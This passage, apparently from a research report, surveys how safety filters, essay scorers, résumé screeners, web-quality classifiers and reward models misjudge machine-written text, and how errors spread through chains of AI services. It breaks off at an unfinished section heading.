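Two filters given the same text can fail in opposite directions because of how their developers trained them and set their thresholds. In Wu and colleagues' test, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged safe texts at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe ones, whether the text was a prompt, a trace or an answer. WildGuard, NemotronGuard and Llama Guard 4 mostly had the reverse problem. Switching from a guard in the first group to one in the second could therefore reduce complaints about blocked answers but let through more harmful answers that nobody notices.

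A filter's error rate also depends on which model wrote the text. The best evidence comes from comparing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in Shen and colleagues' data, which used the same prompts and labellers for both models. Perspective wrongly flagged 18.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53.7% of GPT-4's. The share of hateful texts doesn't affect these rates, because they cover only harmless ones. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, often to emphasise praise, while GPT-3.5 did so in 17%. Perspective probably treated the swearing as a sign of hate. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which may have encouraged the swearing, so GPT-4's ordinary answers might cause far fewer false alarms.

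A detector's misses can't be measured on output from a model that writes no hateful text. When Becker and colleagues repeated the prompts with the current version of GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and gpt-oss (an open OpenAI model), none of them wrote any hateful text, and most of their responses were refusals. The team concludes that detectors do worse on models such as GPT-5 than on older ones, but a detector can't earn an F1 above zero for hateful text if there is none to catch, however few false alarms it raises. These models' outputs can show only how often a detector flags harmless text. To measure misses, a developer would need hateful text from another source, which may not resemble what the upstream model would write if its safeguards failed.

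The format of the text also affects whether a filter misses harm or raises false alarms. The chat guards seem to have missed unsafe actions because the text contained few of the signs they had learned from conversations. A false-news detector can learn to treat machine style itself as a sign of false news, which leads to false alarms. A developer can often guess which error to expect by checking which label machine-like text usually had in the filter's training data, and whether harm in the new format would show in the words themselves. The developer can then test the guess on a small labelled sample of the real upstream model's output, provided the sample includes enough harmful texts to measure the miss rate.

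## Automated scorers of essays, job applications, web pages and answers

An automated scorer measures quality indirectly, through properties that correlated with it in the training examples, such as few spelling mistakes, long words or a tidy layout. These properties were informative in human text partly because they took skill or effort to produce. A language model produces them easily, whether or not the content is good.

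An invented example shows how much information a trace can lose. Suppose that people wrote a collection of essays, that 30% of them are strong, and that 80% of the strong essays and 20% of the weak ones are almost free of errors. The share of strong essays among the error-free ones is then

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

If every writer has a model correct the errors and the arguments stay the same, all the essays are error-free but only 30% are strong, so the absence of errors no longer helps identify the strong ones. If half of the strong writers and half of the weak ones use the model, 39% of the error-free essays are strong. A scorer trained on the original collection, where that share was 63%, would still give error-free essays as much credit as before. In the mixed stream, that is too much even for essays written unaided, because the scorer can't tell them apart from the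 corrected ones.

Machine-generated text causes concept shift for a scorer that uses only a few measured features, because the same feature values should now get a different score. A scorer that uses the whole text may face only covariate shift, because a weak argument is still present in the text.

A higher score can also be correct, since models do improve some texts. Deciding whether a score is too high requires evidence from outside the scorer.

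### Essays

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) runs the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, and uses a scoring engine called e-rater on the test's essays. ETS describes e-rater as suitable for tasks scored on writing quality rather than on the correctness of the writer's claims.

Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models answer two GRE prompts, one of which asked whether governments should fund research with unclear consequences. Each model wrote 100 essays per prompt and was asked for about 500 words. Expert GRE raters, who did not know that any of the essays were written by models, scored them from 0 to 6, and the engine scored the same essays. The table gives the average scores for eight of the ten models.

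| Model | Human raters | Engine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna (13B) | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Mistral (7B) | 3.85 | 4.53 | 0.68 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The engine's average score was higher than the raters' for essays from all ten models. Excluding Llama 1, the average difference was 0.61 points. The engine also distinguished less well between essays, giving 98% of GPT-4's essays a 5, while the raters split them almost evenly between 4 and 5.

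The scoring engine failed most clearly on essays written by Llama 1. Human raters gave 78% of these essays a 2 or lower, and the GRE's scoring guide describes an essay with a 2 as seriously flawed. The engine gave 78.5% of the same essays a 4 or higher.

The engine's features partly explain this. Four of them count errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as punctuation and capital letters) and style. The others measure the average length of words and the number and average length of discourse units, such as main points. None of these features measures whether the argument makes sense. On the engine's scale, Llama 1's essays had about a third as many mechanical errors and about half as many usage errors as essays that people wrote for the GRE in 2021.

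Zhong and colleagues say that the models' language was almost impeccable but their content shallow. The models' advantage in language was uneven. GPT-4o had about half as many mechanical and usage errors as people but nearly as many grammar errors, and Llama 3 did worse than people on style. GPT-4o also used longer words than people and divided its essays into more, shorter units. The study doesn't report how much each feature added to the final score, so it doesn't show which one raised the models' grades most.

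The same seven features could have been used to flag these essays as unusual. Zhong and colleagues trained classifiers on them to separate the 2021 essays from those of one model at a time, and accuracy ranged from 94.8% to 99.5%. They used only unrevised essays, and a chatbot's draft that a student has edited would probably be harder to identify.

#### Is the difference larger than for human essays?

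The engine probably agrees with human raters more closely on human essays than on machine-generated ones, but Zhong and colleagues did not measure this. They collected 200 human essays on the same two prompts as the machine-generated essays and published the essays' features, but not their scores from raters or from the engine. They note that ETS calibrated the engine on human essays and that it agreed well with human scores on them. On the GRE task used in the study, ETS reports that the engine agreed with a human rater more closely than two human raters agreed with each other.

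An automated scorer can agree well with human raters overall and still differ from them for particular groups of writers. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) reports notable differences between the engine's average scores and the raters' for some demographic groups taking the GRE. Part of the 0.61 points could therefore be an error that the engine also makes on some human essays. Having the same raters and the engine score the 200 human essays would show whether it is.

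If the engine is meant to predict the raters' scores, the extra points are an error. But raters are an imperfect standard, and ETS lists severity and leniency among their known errors. In this study, the raters also read many essays on each prompt, and the newer models' essays were more alike in meaning than people's. A rater who has seen the same argument many times may mark it down, while the engine scores each essay separately. A better test would mix a few machine essays into a large set of human ones, have several raters score each essay, and ask for separate marks for language and reasoning. If the machine essays got high marks for language and low marks for reasoning, that would support Zhong and colleagues' explanation.

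The harm also depends on how the score is used. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a check-score model, which compares the engine's score with an assigned one. An inflated engine score does less damage as a check than as the grade itself. If a school averaged one rater's score with the engine's, a difference of 0.6 points would add 0.3 points to the grade.

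### Job applications

Language models now screen résumés, and applicants use the same models to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tests whether a screening model is more likely to choose résumés it wrote.

The researchers used 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, written by job seekers before language models became common. Each résumé had a summary, a few sentences in which the applicant describes their experience and goals. They deleted the summary and had a language model write a new one of 30 to 80 words from the rest of the résumé. They then showed the model both summaries, in random order, and asked which candidate was stronger. They did this with nine models.

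Bias here is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human one. A bias of 82% therefore means the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time. The raw bias ranged from 26% to 98% for eight of the nine models.

Xu, Li and Jiang then adjusted for features such as length, tone, sentence structure and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still had a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias was 28% for Mistral-7B, 12% for a small Llama model and zero for the smallest Llama model.

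#### What the preference is for

Some of the bias may reflect better summaries. The researchers describe the two versions as equivalent because they concern the same candidate, but the screening model saw only the summaries, which could contain different facts. In one example, the applicant wrote about wanting to work in customer service and resolving network problems. GPT-4o's version listed a university degree, two languages, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. An employer seeing only these two texts might reasonably prefer the second. Adjusting for length and tone doesn't remove this difference in content.

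A second version of the experiment addresses the problem better by having the models rewrite the applicant's own summary for clarity, with instructions to preserve the applicant's experience and qualifications. The bias was usually smaller but remained in most models, and in some it was still above 90%. The rewrites may still have changed some facts, since the earlier essay studies found that models can change content even when asked only to improve the wording.

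Most of the large effect seems to be a preference for model writing over human writing, rather than a preference by models for their own writing. When GPT-4o chose between its own summaries and DeepSeek-V3's, it favoured DeepSeek's by 39 percentage points. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by only 12 points and over Llama 3.3's by only 15.5. Llama 3.3 showed little preference for its own. An applicant might therefore gain from using a chatbot even if the employer uses a different one.

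#### The simulated shortlists

To estimate the effect on applicants, the researchers simulated shortlisting with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 as screeners, with 30 runs for each occupation. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the human summary and once with the screener's, and the screener picked four of the ten résumés.

Averaged over the three screeners, résumés with a summary written by the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. The 60% could be a ratio or a difference in percentage points, because the paper uses "more likely" for percentage-point differences elsewhere. Résumés with the screener's summaries filled about 2.5 of the four places instead of two if it is a ratio, and about 3.2 if it is a difference between the shares of places.

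The simulation compared two versions of the same applicant. In a real pool, applicants also differ in experience, which may outweigh the wording, and the advantage of using a model will shrink as more applicants use one. The simulation also had no job description, which an employer would use to judge whether a candidate fits.

#### Whether people agreed

The researchers hired 18 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to judge the summaries, and did not describe any of them as recruiters. Three people judged each of six comparisons. Each person judged 30 pairs and could consult the original résumé. The researchers report that the models chose their own summaries over human ones even where these judges preferred the human version.

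The sample was too small to measure modest effects. For Llama 3.3 against GPT-4o, the estimated bias was 13%, with a confidence interval from −22% to 47%. The judges also rated how well the summaries were written, while a recruiter has to predict job performance.

Telling the screener not to consider whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61% and Llama 3.3's from 79% to 30%. If the models had chosen purely on quality, this instruction should have made little difference. But the models were also told in the same instruction to focus on the quality of the content, which may have changed how they judged.

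Adding two small Llama models and taking a majority vote reduced GPT-4o's bias further, to 30%. This doesn't show that the choices improved. The small models had little bias, but they may also have judged résumés poorly, and adding near-random votes would reduce bias too.

The deciding evidence would be how candidates perform after hiring. An employer could randomly assign candidates to be shortlisted by either their original summaries or model-written ones, then compare interview results and later performance. Xu, Li and Jiang cite a study in which writing assistance improved résumés and increased hiring, so human employers also respond to polish. That result does not show that the applicants who got help are better at the job.

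### Web pages

*Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (Bahri, Metzler and colleagues, 2020) found that web pages that looked machine-written tended to be of low quality. The test used a detector that OpenAI had trained to recognise text from GPT-2, its 2019 model. The detector was not trained on any quality labels.

The researchers ran a detector of machine-generated text on a sample of 500 million English web pages. They picked 105 long pages, 35 each from those with the lowest, middle and highest detector scores, and two people rated the language as incomprehensible, comprehensible but poorly written, or reasonably well written. The detector's scores had a correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, compared with 0.45 for a classifier trained to recognise spam emails. Picking pages from the extremes makes correlations look stronger, so the detector's scores would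 probably have matched human ratings less closely on ordinary pages.

The pages that the detector marked as low quality included keyword-stuffed advertisements, machine translations and sites selling essays. Its ability to identify such pages depended on machine text being bad. GPT-2's text often drifted off topic, so a detector that learned to recognise it also learned to recognise incoherent text.

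#### How the signal reversed

Companies use quality filters to choose web pages for training language models. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two such filters scored some generated text above real web text. The generated text read like technical documentation, but most of it contained errors of fact or logic.

The filter from DCLM, a public project on selecting training data, scored 42.6% of the generated text above its threshold for keeping text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered web archive. The other filter, FineWeb-Edu, rates a page's educational value from 0 to 5. The generated text averaged 1.21, and text from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages, averaged 1.14.

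The FineWeb-Edu difference is too small to mean much. In *It's All Training* (2026), the same classifier gave another sample of FineWeb an average of 1.21, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.33. Two samples of the same collection might therefore differ by about as much as 1.14 and 1.21 do. The DCLM difference is far larger, but DCLM's full pipeline removed nearly all of the generated text because its other rules rejected it.

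One reason for the reversal is that generators now write coherent text, so a filter that looks for incoherence rejects little of it. Another reason is the filters' training data. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes how DCLM's developers trained their filter. The examples of good text were a mixture of OpenHermes 2.5 (a synthetic collection of instructions and answers) and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. The examples of bad text were random web pages. A classifier trained this way can score a page highly because the page resembles a chatbot's answer.

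The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from quality scores that Llama 3 had assigned, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). If Llama 3 favoured prose like its own, the classifier may have learned to do the same. The clearest case of training data that could teach this preference is in *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a filter for which a model had written 190,000 of the 200,000 examples of good text. The bad examples were web documents that another model had rated poorly. A classifier could tell most of the good examples from the bad ones by recognising machine writing.

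Much of the machine text used to train these quality filters was labelled good, so the filters can favour pages written in a machine style. The false-news detectors that Su and colleagues trained learned the opposite, and counted machine style against a story. Neither rule has much to do with whether a new text is accurate.

#### Whether generated pages deserve their scores

By the 2020 standard, many of them do. The human raters in that study judged only whether a page was comprehensible and well written, so a fluent page full of false claims could have received the top rating. A search engine that wants to send readers to accurate pages needs a different standard, under which a high score for such a page is an error.

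The 2026 comparison also mixes authorship with format. Technical documentation may score well because it explains something, whoever wrote it. A fairer test would compare the scores of human-written documentation on similar topics with those of machine rewrites of it. If the rewrites kept the same facts but scored higher, the wording would be responsible.

A training filter is judged by how well a model performs after training on the text it selects. *It's All Training* shows why a quality score can't replace this test. The paper used the FineWeb-Edu classifier to score 100 documents from each of six collections, including its own SYNTH, which was written entirely by models. The aim was to check that an earlier quality measure did not simply reward encyclopedic style, and SYNTH scored highest. But the classifier was trained on a language model's ratings, so its agreement with the earlier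 measure is weaker evidence than agreement from human readers would be.

Scoring documents one at a time also misses any lack of variety between them. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated comments on YouTube videos with up to 15 models per video. The comments remained usable under the kind of filtering developers apply to training data, and they helped in later training. But even the most varied mixture was less diverse than human comments, so the collection may be worse than a human one even if each comment deserves its score.

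### Answers

Developers use the scores from reward models to train language models. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% predicted chance of being preferred. Suppose the reward model has learned to add one point for bold type. If a bold answer's content is worth half a point less than a plain answer's, the bold answer will still score half a point higher, and its predicted chance of being preferred will be 62%.

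Unlike the other scorers, reward models have usually been trained on machine-written answers from the start, but they still reward surface artifacts. These artifacts are even easier to produce here, because training pushes the upstream model towards whatever scores well.

#### The 2024 measurements

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared preferred and rejected answers in four collections of preference judgments and found that the preferred answers were longer in all four. When users of a public comparison site made the choices, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. When GPT-4 made them, on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239. These differences don't prove a bias toward length, because the preferred answers may have contained more information.

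Their second test controls for content. They took answers that used a format such as bold type, removed only that format, and had seven preference models compare the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each format. A model that ignored the format would choose the formatted version half the time. The table gives the results for five of the models, with ties counted as half a win.

| Preference model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links |
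|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic (8B) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% |
| ArmoRM (8B) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |
| FsfairX (8B) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias (8B) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |

Six of the seven models favoured bold type. Five favoured lists, and a sixth, ArmoRM, chose them 50.5% of the time, which is no different from chance. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic strongly preferred answers with emoji, while FsfairX chose them only 15% of the time. Switching reward models may therefore reverse the effect of a format instead of removing it. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases, preferred lists more strongly than FsfairX did.

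A little data is enough to create such a preference. The researchers trained a reward model on a collection from which they had removed answers with lists, and it chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data, raised this rate to 77.5%. For bold type, the rate rose from 57.5% to 88%. They then used four of their reward models to train Llama 3, and all four resulting models used bold type and lists more often than the original.

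The human judgments in the study also favoured longer answers, bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4's did. If a reward model is meant to predict what people will choose, it should give some extra credit for formatting. A list can also make instructions easier to follow. But a model that chooses the bold version in 98% of pairs with the same words probably overrates bold type, and showing people those pairs would reveal by how much. Researchers could test whether formatting helps by asking readers to use the answers, for example by following a set of instructions, and counting their mistakes.

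#### Whether the bias has persisted

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers in which style conflicts with human preference. The models chose the preferred answer in 20.3% to 50.7% of pairs, and four of them did clearly worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, the newest of the five, scored 22.9%.

The test contains only pairs chosen to mislead a scorer that relies on style, so these low scores don't mean that the models usually misjudge answers. But the extra credit for style is undeserved in these pairs, because people saw both answers and preferred the other one. On a separate benchmark of hard pairs, the same models averaged 52.5%. Editing the reward models to weaken their response to features such as length and confidence raised their average on the style test from about 33% to 51%, which is still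 close to guessing.

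## Chains of AI services that read each other's output

Text often passes through several AI services before it reaches a component. Suppose a company handles phone complaints with four services. One transcribes the call, another translates the transcript into English, a third summarises the translation, and a classifier labels the summary urgent or routine. A different team built each service and tested it on input from people. All four passed, but no team tested its service on the previous service's output.

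### How services that pass their own tests fail together

A customer says that her heater smells of burning plastic. The translator writes that it smells of plastic, a mistake too small to lower its average quality score by much. The summariser leaves out the smell because new appliances often smell of plastic. The classifier, which receives only the summary, labels the complaint routine, so nobody calls the customer back that day. Each service makes at most a minor mistake.

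The services may also fail because each one passes on text of a kind that the next was never tested on. Suppose that at each of the four steps, 95% of the inputs are within the service's validated range. Then

share of complaints in range at all four steps = 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

Each team would report that one input in 20 falls outside its range, but nearly one complaint in five would fall outside the range of at least one of the four steps. With ten steps, only 60% would stay in range throughout. To keep 95% of complaints in range through four steps, each step would need 98.7% of its inputs in range.

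The 81% does not measure accuracy, because a service can handle an unfamiliar input correctly or make a mistake on a familiar one. The figure also depends on three assumptions.

Multiplying four 95% success rates to get 81% assumes that failures at each step are independent. If the same 5% of complaints fail at every step, perhaps because they are very long, 95% get through all four. If a different 5% fail at each step, 80% do. So if each step's rate really is 95%, dependence can make the 81% estimate much too low but only slightly too high.

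**Unchanged rates.** The 95% probably won't hold inside the chain, because the teams measured it on input from people. If the first service keeps its 95% and the other three drop to 85% on machine-generated text, the share is 0.95 × 0.85³, or 58%. The exact calculation uses each service's rate on the inputs that actually reach it:

P(all in range) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

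where P(3 | 1, 2), for example, is the share of inputs in range at step 3 among those that were in range at steps 1 and 2.

Under the formula, a complaint that leaves the range never returns. If each later step brought 30% of the lost complaints back into range, about 88% of all complaints would be in range at the fourth step.

A service can recover from an earlier error more easily if it still has access to the original. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar et al., 2026), medical students acted out five consultations in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. Two AI scribes then wrote notes from the recordings, which also contained the original speech. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes and the other 12. In some of the other cases, the scribe recovered what was originally said. For example, one note mentioned a child's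 wheezing that the interpreter had left out.

The scribes repeated 18 of 20 mistakes in interpreting patients, counting both scribes together, but only 5 of 20 in interpreting clinicians. Some mistakes also led to new ones. When the interpreter left "black stools" out of a doctor's question, both scribes wrote that the patient had denied having them. Twenty scripted mistakes are too few for precise rates, and a person made them rather than an AI service. Still, the scribes repeated more than half, even though their audio included the original speech. The complaint classifier receives only the summary, so it is much less likely to detect a mistake.

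### AI-written notes in hospital records

AI services now both write notes in hospital records and read earlier ones. Liu and colleagues tested how AI-written notes affect a model that reads the record later. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a research collection of hospital records that predates AI note-writing. The model, which they call the reader, received all the notes written before discharge and wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers compared its text with the clinician's version.

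Before the reader saw a record, the researchers inserted notes of about 200 words at random points until these made up between 5% and 50% of the record. In one version, the open model Qwen3.8-27B wrote the notes as summaries of the record so far. In others, the notes were either copied from earlier human notes or made of template text with no facts about the patient, and they matched the AI summaries in length and position. In a further control, Qwen rephrased the copied human notes.

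The table compares the main reader's output on these versions. ROUGE-L measures how closely a text matches the clinician's, using the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Changes in ROUGE-L and in the share of supported claims are in percentage points.

| Comparison | Measure | 10% inserted | 25% inserted | 50% inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summaries against copied human notes | ROUGE-L | −0.35 | −0.66 | −0.93 |
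| | Claims per text | +2.0 | +4.1 | +5.4 |
| | Claims supported by the clinician's version | −1.2 | −3.7 | −3.5 |
| Rephrased human notes against copied human notes | ROUGE-L | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| | Claims per text | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| | Claims supported by the clinician's version | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

The AI summaries made the reader's text slightly worse, while the rephrased human notes had almost no effect. The decline must therefore come from the content of the AI summaries, not from AI wording alone. Added length doesn't explain it either, because copied human notes and template text mostly left the results close to those on the original record.

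The decline is about half as large as the variation between runs for a single text, so nobody would notice it in one record. But with a quarter of the record inserted, ROUGE-L fell by 0.66 to 1.13 points for all seven readers, which came from four model families. It fell by 0.57 points when a second model, Nemotron, wrote the notes. When Qwen read its own notes, the decline was about the same as the main reader's.

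The AI summaries seem to have padded the later text with extra detail without making it false more often. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician's version barely changed, and a claim counted as unsupported could be a true detail that the clinician left out. The prompt for the inserted notes asked for extra supporting detail to reach the target length, which may have led the reader to include more detail. But at the largest dose, a model judge rated the reader's accuracy 0.37 to 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale, depending on the comparison text.

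#### Diagnoses that the record does not support

The same study tested what happens when an upstream service adds a diagnosis that the record doesn't support. Qwen rephrased a passage from a human note, then made a second version that also mentioned a new diagnosis as possible or not ruled out. The reader wrote a hospital summary from each version. The researchers counted a diagnosis as carried over if it appeared in the second summary but not in the first.

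The main reader carried over 24.6% of the diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main condition and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The readers almost always kept the hedge, and at most 0.6% of pairs led to a summary that stated the diagnosis as confirmed.

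Standard quality measures didn't reveal the problem. The researchers compared text similarity and model-judged quality with and without the added diagnosis in 70 combinations of measure, reader and type of diagnosis. Only two showed a statistically detectable change, fewer than the three or four expected by chance. One extra diagnosis changes only a few words of a summary, so a score for the whole text barely moves.

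The reader arguably did its job in these cases, since it was told to write only from the notes and keep any hedges, and the notes did mention the diagnosis. A test of whether the reader follows the record would count the summary as correct. The two readers that the model judge rated most accurate on the original records carried over the most diagnoses, and the one it rated least accurate carried over the fewest. With only six readers, this could be a coincidence, but choosing a reader by its own test scores may not reduce this kind of failure.

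The form of the insertion also affects how often a diagnosis is carried over. The main reader carried over only 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones that Nemotron inserted. Nemotron's insertions added about 5 or 6 words, while Qwen's added about 16. Insertions of similar length from the two models were carried over at similar rates.

These rates are for diagnoses that the researchers planted, so they don't measure how often AI scribes add unsupported diagnoses. If scribes added an unsupported diagnosis to 4% of records (a hypothetical rate), and the main reader repeated a quarter of them, about 1% of summaries would contain one. Qwen inserted most of the diagnoses and judged whether they had carried over, but a second judge from another company got nearly the same rates (23.8% and 15.6%).

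Some of the planted diagnoses may also have been reasonable. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and considered only 14 of the diagnoses unsupported. The team had checked for each diagnosis by searching the record for its official name and some synonyms, which could miss other names for it. Of the 14, seven had carried over, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or changes in care. (Half of the pairs in the review were chosen because the diagnosis had carried over, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of the rate.)

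The researchers tested only open models and inserted AI notes once, without feeding each generation of notes into the next. Repeated reading could increase the exposure. If four services each summarised the same record and independently had a 24.6% chance of repeating the diagnosis, it would appear in at least one summary 68% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because the services would tend to repeat the same diagnoses. But the next service might also treat a repeated diagnosis as better supported.

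### Repeated translation and retelling

Longer chains show whether the damage keeps growing. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. They used 150 texts from each of three collections. A stronger model checked how many facts in each new version were supported by the original.

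One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrote off a passing car. After ten rounds of translation into Thai and back, it was about a bus that was fined $50,000 because a large rock came off it. After 100 rounds, it was about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation following a collision with a rock and an explosion.

The loss of facts depended heavily on the intermediate language. Texts kept most of their facts for longer with French, German or Dutch and lost them fastest with Thai. Chains that used two models and both French and Thai kept only 6.3% of the facts supported after ten rounds, far worse than chains with French alone. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5.4%. Mixing models did not have a consistent effect. Llama and Mistral together lost more facts than either alone through French, but through Thai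 their loss fell between the two.

Temperature, the randomness setting, also made a large difference. In a smaller test with 30 news stories, a Llama model at a temperature close to zero lost a few facts in the first two rounds of translation through French and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it kept losing them. A constant loss rate like the 5% in the complaints example would overestimate the damage in a long chain at low temperature, because most of the loss comes early. All the models in the study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may lose less.

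Text can also change in style as it passes down a chain. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 human texts through chains of 50 steps. Each step received only the previous step's text, with an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models and measured the toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length of each version.

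They used the change over a whole chain to estimate where a property would settle. They fitted a straight line,

value at the end = I + s × value at the start

If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the value towards a fixed point, I / (1 − s), called an attractor. In an invented example, I is 300 characters and s is 0.4. A text of 1,000 characters would have 700 after one pass through the chain and 580 after two, and would approach 500. The strength of the attractor is 1 − |s|, here 0.6. A strength close to 1 means the starting text hardly influences the result.

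Every combination of model, task and property had a fixed point, but its position varied between models. For example, GPT-3.5 made texts shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini made them longer. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and usually fell quickly to near zero. An automatic classifier measured toxicity, so part of the fall could reflect wording changes that affect the classifier.

Testing a single step is a poor way to predict these effects over a long chain. When the models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's output was less toxic than Llama 3's after one step, but Llama 3's was much less toxic after nine. A developer choosing the less toxic model from a one-step test would therefore have picked the more toxic one for a nine-step chain.

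### Do the instructions determine the result?

A chain's fidelity depends so much on its instructions that a result from one chain may not apply to another. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of experiments that use language models to simulate human groups, tested this on a telephone game with 15 agents, each originally told to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster. The chain without the phrase did not differ significantly from one told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the p-value was 0.079, so there may still be a modest difference.

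The audit treats the accuracy instruction as a flaw because the experiment was meant to show how messages naturally change when people pass them on. In a test of a chain of software services, the instruction is part of the system, so the test should include it if the product does. The result applies only to the prompt tested.

The other retelling studies support this. Perez and colleagues found that looser tasks led to stronger attractors, which were strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". Mohamed and colleagues tried three translation prompts and found that the strictest, which forbade adding, omitting or changing any detail, preserved the most. Their conclusion that distortion is inevitable may therefore be too strong for chains with strict prompts, low temperature and better models.

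### Message formats in agent relays

AI agents often hand work to each other in messages, and their developers can choose the format. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested whether the format affects what information survives these handoffs. Each test began with a brief containing 12 invented facts, such as a task's owner, a deadline or a rule about when to deploy software. Six agents in turn received only the previous message and had to pass on the complete brief. A separate grading step then answered 12 questions from each message, and a program compared the answers with the facts used to write the brief.

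With a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, at least 97.3% of the facts remained after all six steps in every format. Asking each agent to analyse the brief before passing it on made the messages 24% to 53% longer but changed the share of facts that remained by less than 2 percentage points.

A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, lost far more. The table gives its results for four of the five formats. JSON is a standard format for structured data, and here it has six fixed fields. "Triples" are lines with a subject, a relation and an object.

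| Format | Facts right after one step | Points lost over the next five steps | Facts right after six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact, name and number | 96.2% | 14.5 | 81.7% |
| JSON with fixed fields | 80.0% | 4.7 | 75.3% |
| Lines with a label and a value | 76.5% | 14.2 | 62.3% |
| Triples | 81.9% | 20.7 | 61.2% |

Free prose without the instruction lost 21.8 points over the last five steps. The small model was poor at converting a brief into JSON but copied the resulting JSON well. Careful prose was still ahead of JSON after six steps, though the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Zeng extrapolates from the measured rates to estimate that JSON would overtake careful prose after nine or ten steps. A constant loss per step is again a poor model of a chain, since JSON lost 20 points in the first step and an average of less than one point in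 each later step.

To test whether chains recover from errors, Zeng replaced the task owner's name with a wrong one after the third step in chains run by the small model. The wrong name was still in the message after the sixth step in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The right name survived about as often in matching chains without the change. The agents couldn't have corrected the name, because they saw only the previous message and none of the other facts identified the owner.

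The error also did no detectable damage to the other 11 facts in the brief, though the confidence intervals allow for some, up to 13 points for free prose. A wrong fact that other facts depend on, such as the date from which a schedule is calculated, might do more harm than a wrong name.

The relay test used synthetic briefs and only two main models, which differ in more than size. It also told every agent to preserve everything, while many real services summarise, select or decide. Zeng cites another study in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegated work. A loss of 5% at each stage would have left accuracy at about 70%. Zeng attributes such collapses to stages that transform the content instead of passing it on. The complaints chain translates and summarises, so it is closer to that kind of work than to the relay test.

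### Feedback between a ranker and what people publish

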